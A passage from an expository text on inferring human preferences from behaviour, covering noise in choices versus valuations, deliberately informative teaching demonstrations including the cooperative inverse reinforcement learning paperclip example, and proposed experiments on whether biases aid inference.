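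Unequal noise can produce such gaps even if preferences are stable. Suppose a gamble is worth 10 dollars to someone. The values they state vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, but their choices are noisier, as if the value varied with a standard deviation of 4.

| Certain amount offered | Valuations that favour the certain amount | Choices of the certain amount |
|---|---|---|
| 8 dollars | 16% | 31% |
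| 10 dollars | 50% | 50% |
| 12 dollars | 84% | 69% |

This person seems more cautious in choices than in valuations when the offer is 8 dollars, and less cautious when it is 12 dollars. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that real choices are about twice as variable as valuations. In about 70 per cent of the paired answers in their data, the offer was below the average valuation, so the extra variability in choices may explain some of the apparent caution.

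They therefore used a weaker test. If preferences and noise are symmetric and independent of each other, a majority should favour the safer option by both measures or by neither. Only 20 per cent of the earlier experiments and 12 per cent of the paired ones broke this rule by more than chance would explain.

O'Donoghue and colleagues got a different answer from a more demanding test. They divided the paired experiments into 84 groups, with the same valuation task used throughout each group, and assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed. In 77 or 82 per cent of the groups, depending on the statistical method, they rejected the hypothesis that choices and valuations reflected the same average preference. Choices tended to be more cautious than valuations when people compared a certain amount with a two-outcome gamble, but less cautious when the gamble had three outcomes.

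One stable preference can therefore explain most of the older evidence, but under these assumptions it doesn't explain both tasks in the more detailed data. The assumptions may be wrong, since the valuations were not symmetric. A learner that combines choices with valuations should at least allow for different amounts of noise in each, and even then a single reward function may not explain both.

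### Mistakes made on purpose

People might be able to make useful errors deliberately, even if their natural errors are hard to model. Chan and colleagues found that a simulated driver who looked only a few steps ahead revealed more about the value of speed. This suggests training people to give short-sighted demonstrations, perhaps in a simulator, where leaving the road would do no harm. The learner would then know roughly how far ahead the person was looking, instead of having to infer it.

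Research on teaching shows that people can depart from efficient behaviour in informative ways. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues compared people performing a task with people trying to teach it. The teachers changed their behaviour to make the goal clearer. Standard inverse reinforcement learning methods learned more from the teachers' demonstrations, even though those methods assume the demonstrator is only doing the task.

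In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) explain why this can be worthwhile. They study a person and a robot who share a goal that only the person knows. In one example, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. The person does best in the demonstration by making two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees this will probably infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes afterwards.

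A teacher departs from optimal behavior deliberately, to reveal something, and can stop when the lesson is over. People with a bias can't choose which preferences it reveals, and may not know they have it. The short-sighted person on the icy grid revealed something about the nearer reward but hid the value of the larger one, whereas a good teacher could have shown both. The evidence on teaching therefore supports asking people for informative demonstrations, but it doesn't show that their unintended biases are informative.

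It also raises doubts about training people to be short-sighted. They might follow the instructions imperfectly, and their own biases would still affect their behavior. If they understood their preferences well enough to teach those preferences, asking them to show what matters would be more direct. Short-sighted demonstrations might be more useful for preferences that people act on but can't easily explain.

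### Testing the claim without a known reward

Chan and colleagues' evidence that biases help comes entirely from simulations. Two related studies used real people, but neither showed that a learner recovered people's preferences more accurately because those people were biased. Ghosal and colleagues' user study compared different assumptions about the same people's error rates, and the study using recordings of Lunar Lander players tested whether better models of their play led to better inferences.

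To show that systematic errors make real people's preferences easier to infer, researchers would have to compare biased people with less biased ones who had the same preferences, and give the learner a good model of each group. They would also need to know the true preferences. Chan and colleagues point out that asking people for them may not help, because the same biases might distort the answers.

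For example, if researchers assumed that the office worker wasn't short-sighted, they would record buns as the worker's true preference. A learner that made the same mistake would get a perfect score, and one that correctly inferred a preference for soup would seem to fail. Kaufmann and colleagues face a similar difficulty in measuring how well a model captures strength of preference, because real datasets generally don't include people's true values.

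An experiment could test whether limited foresight can make real people's goals easier to infer. Researchers could pay people for points in a maze, so that the true rewards are known, and show half of them the whole maze and the others only the nearest squares. A learning algorithm would then infer from people's moves how many points each square was worth. If it did better with the people who saw less, this would be direct evidence that limited foresight can help. But the display would be what limited those people's foresight, and they would be pursuing the experimenters' goals.

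Researchers could check inferences about people's own goals against a choice that the suspected bias barely affects, such as the office worker's choice when both lunches are already on the desk. They would still have to assume that no other bias affects that choice.
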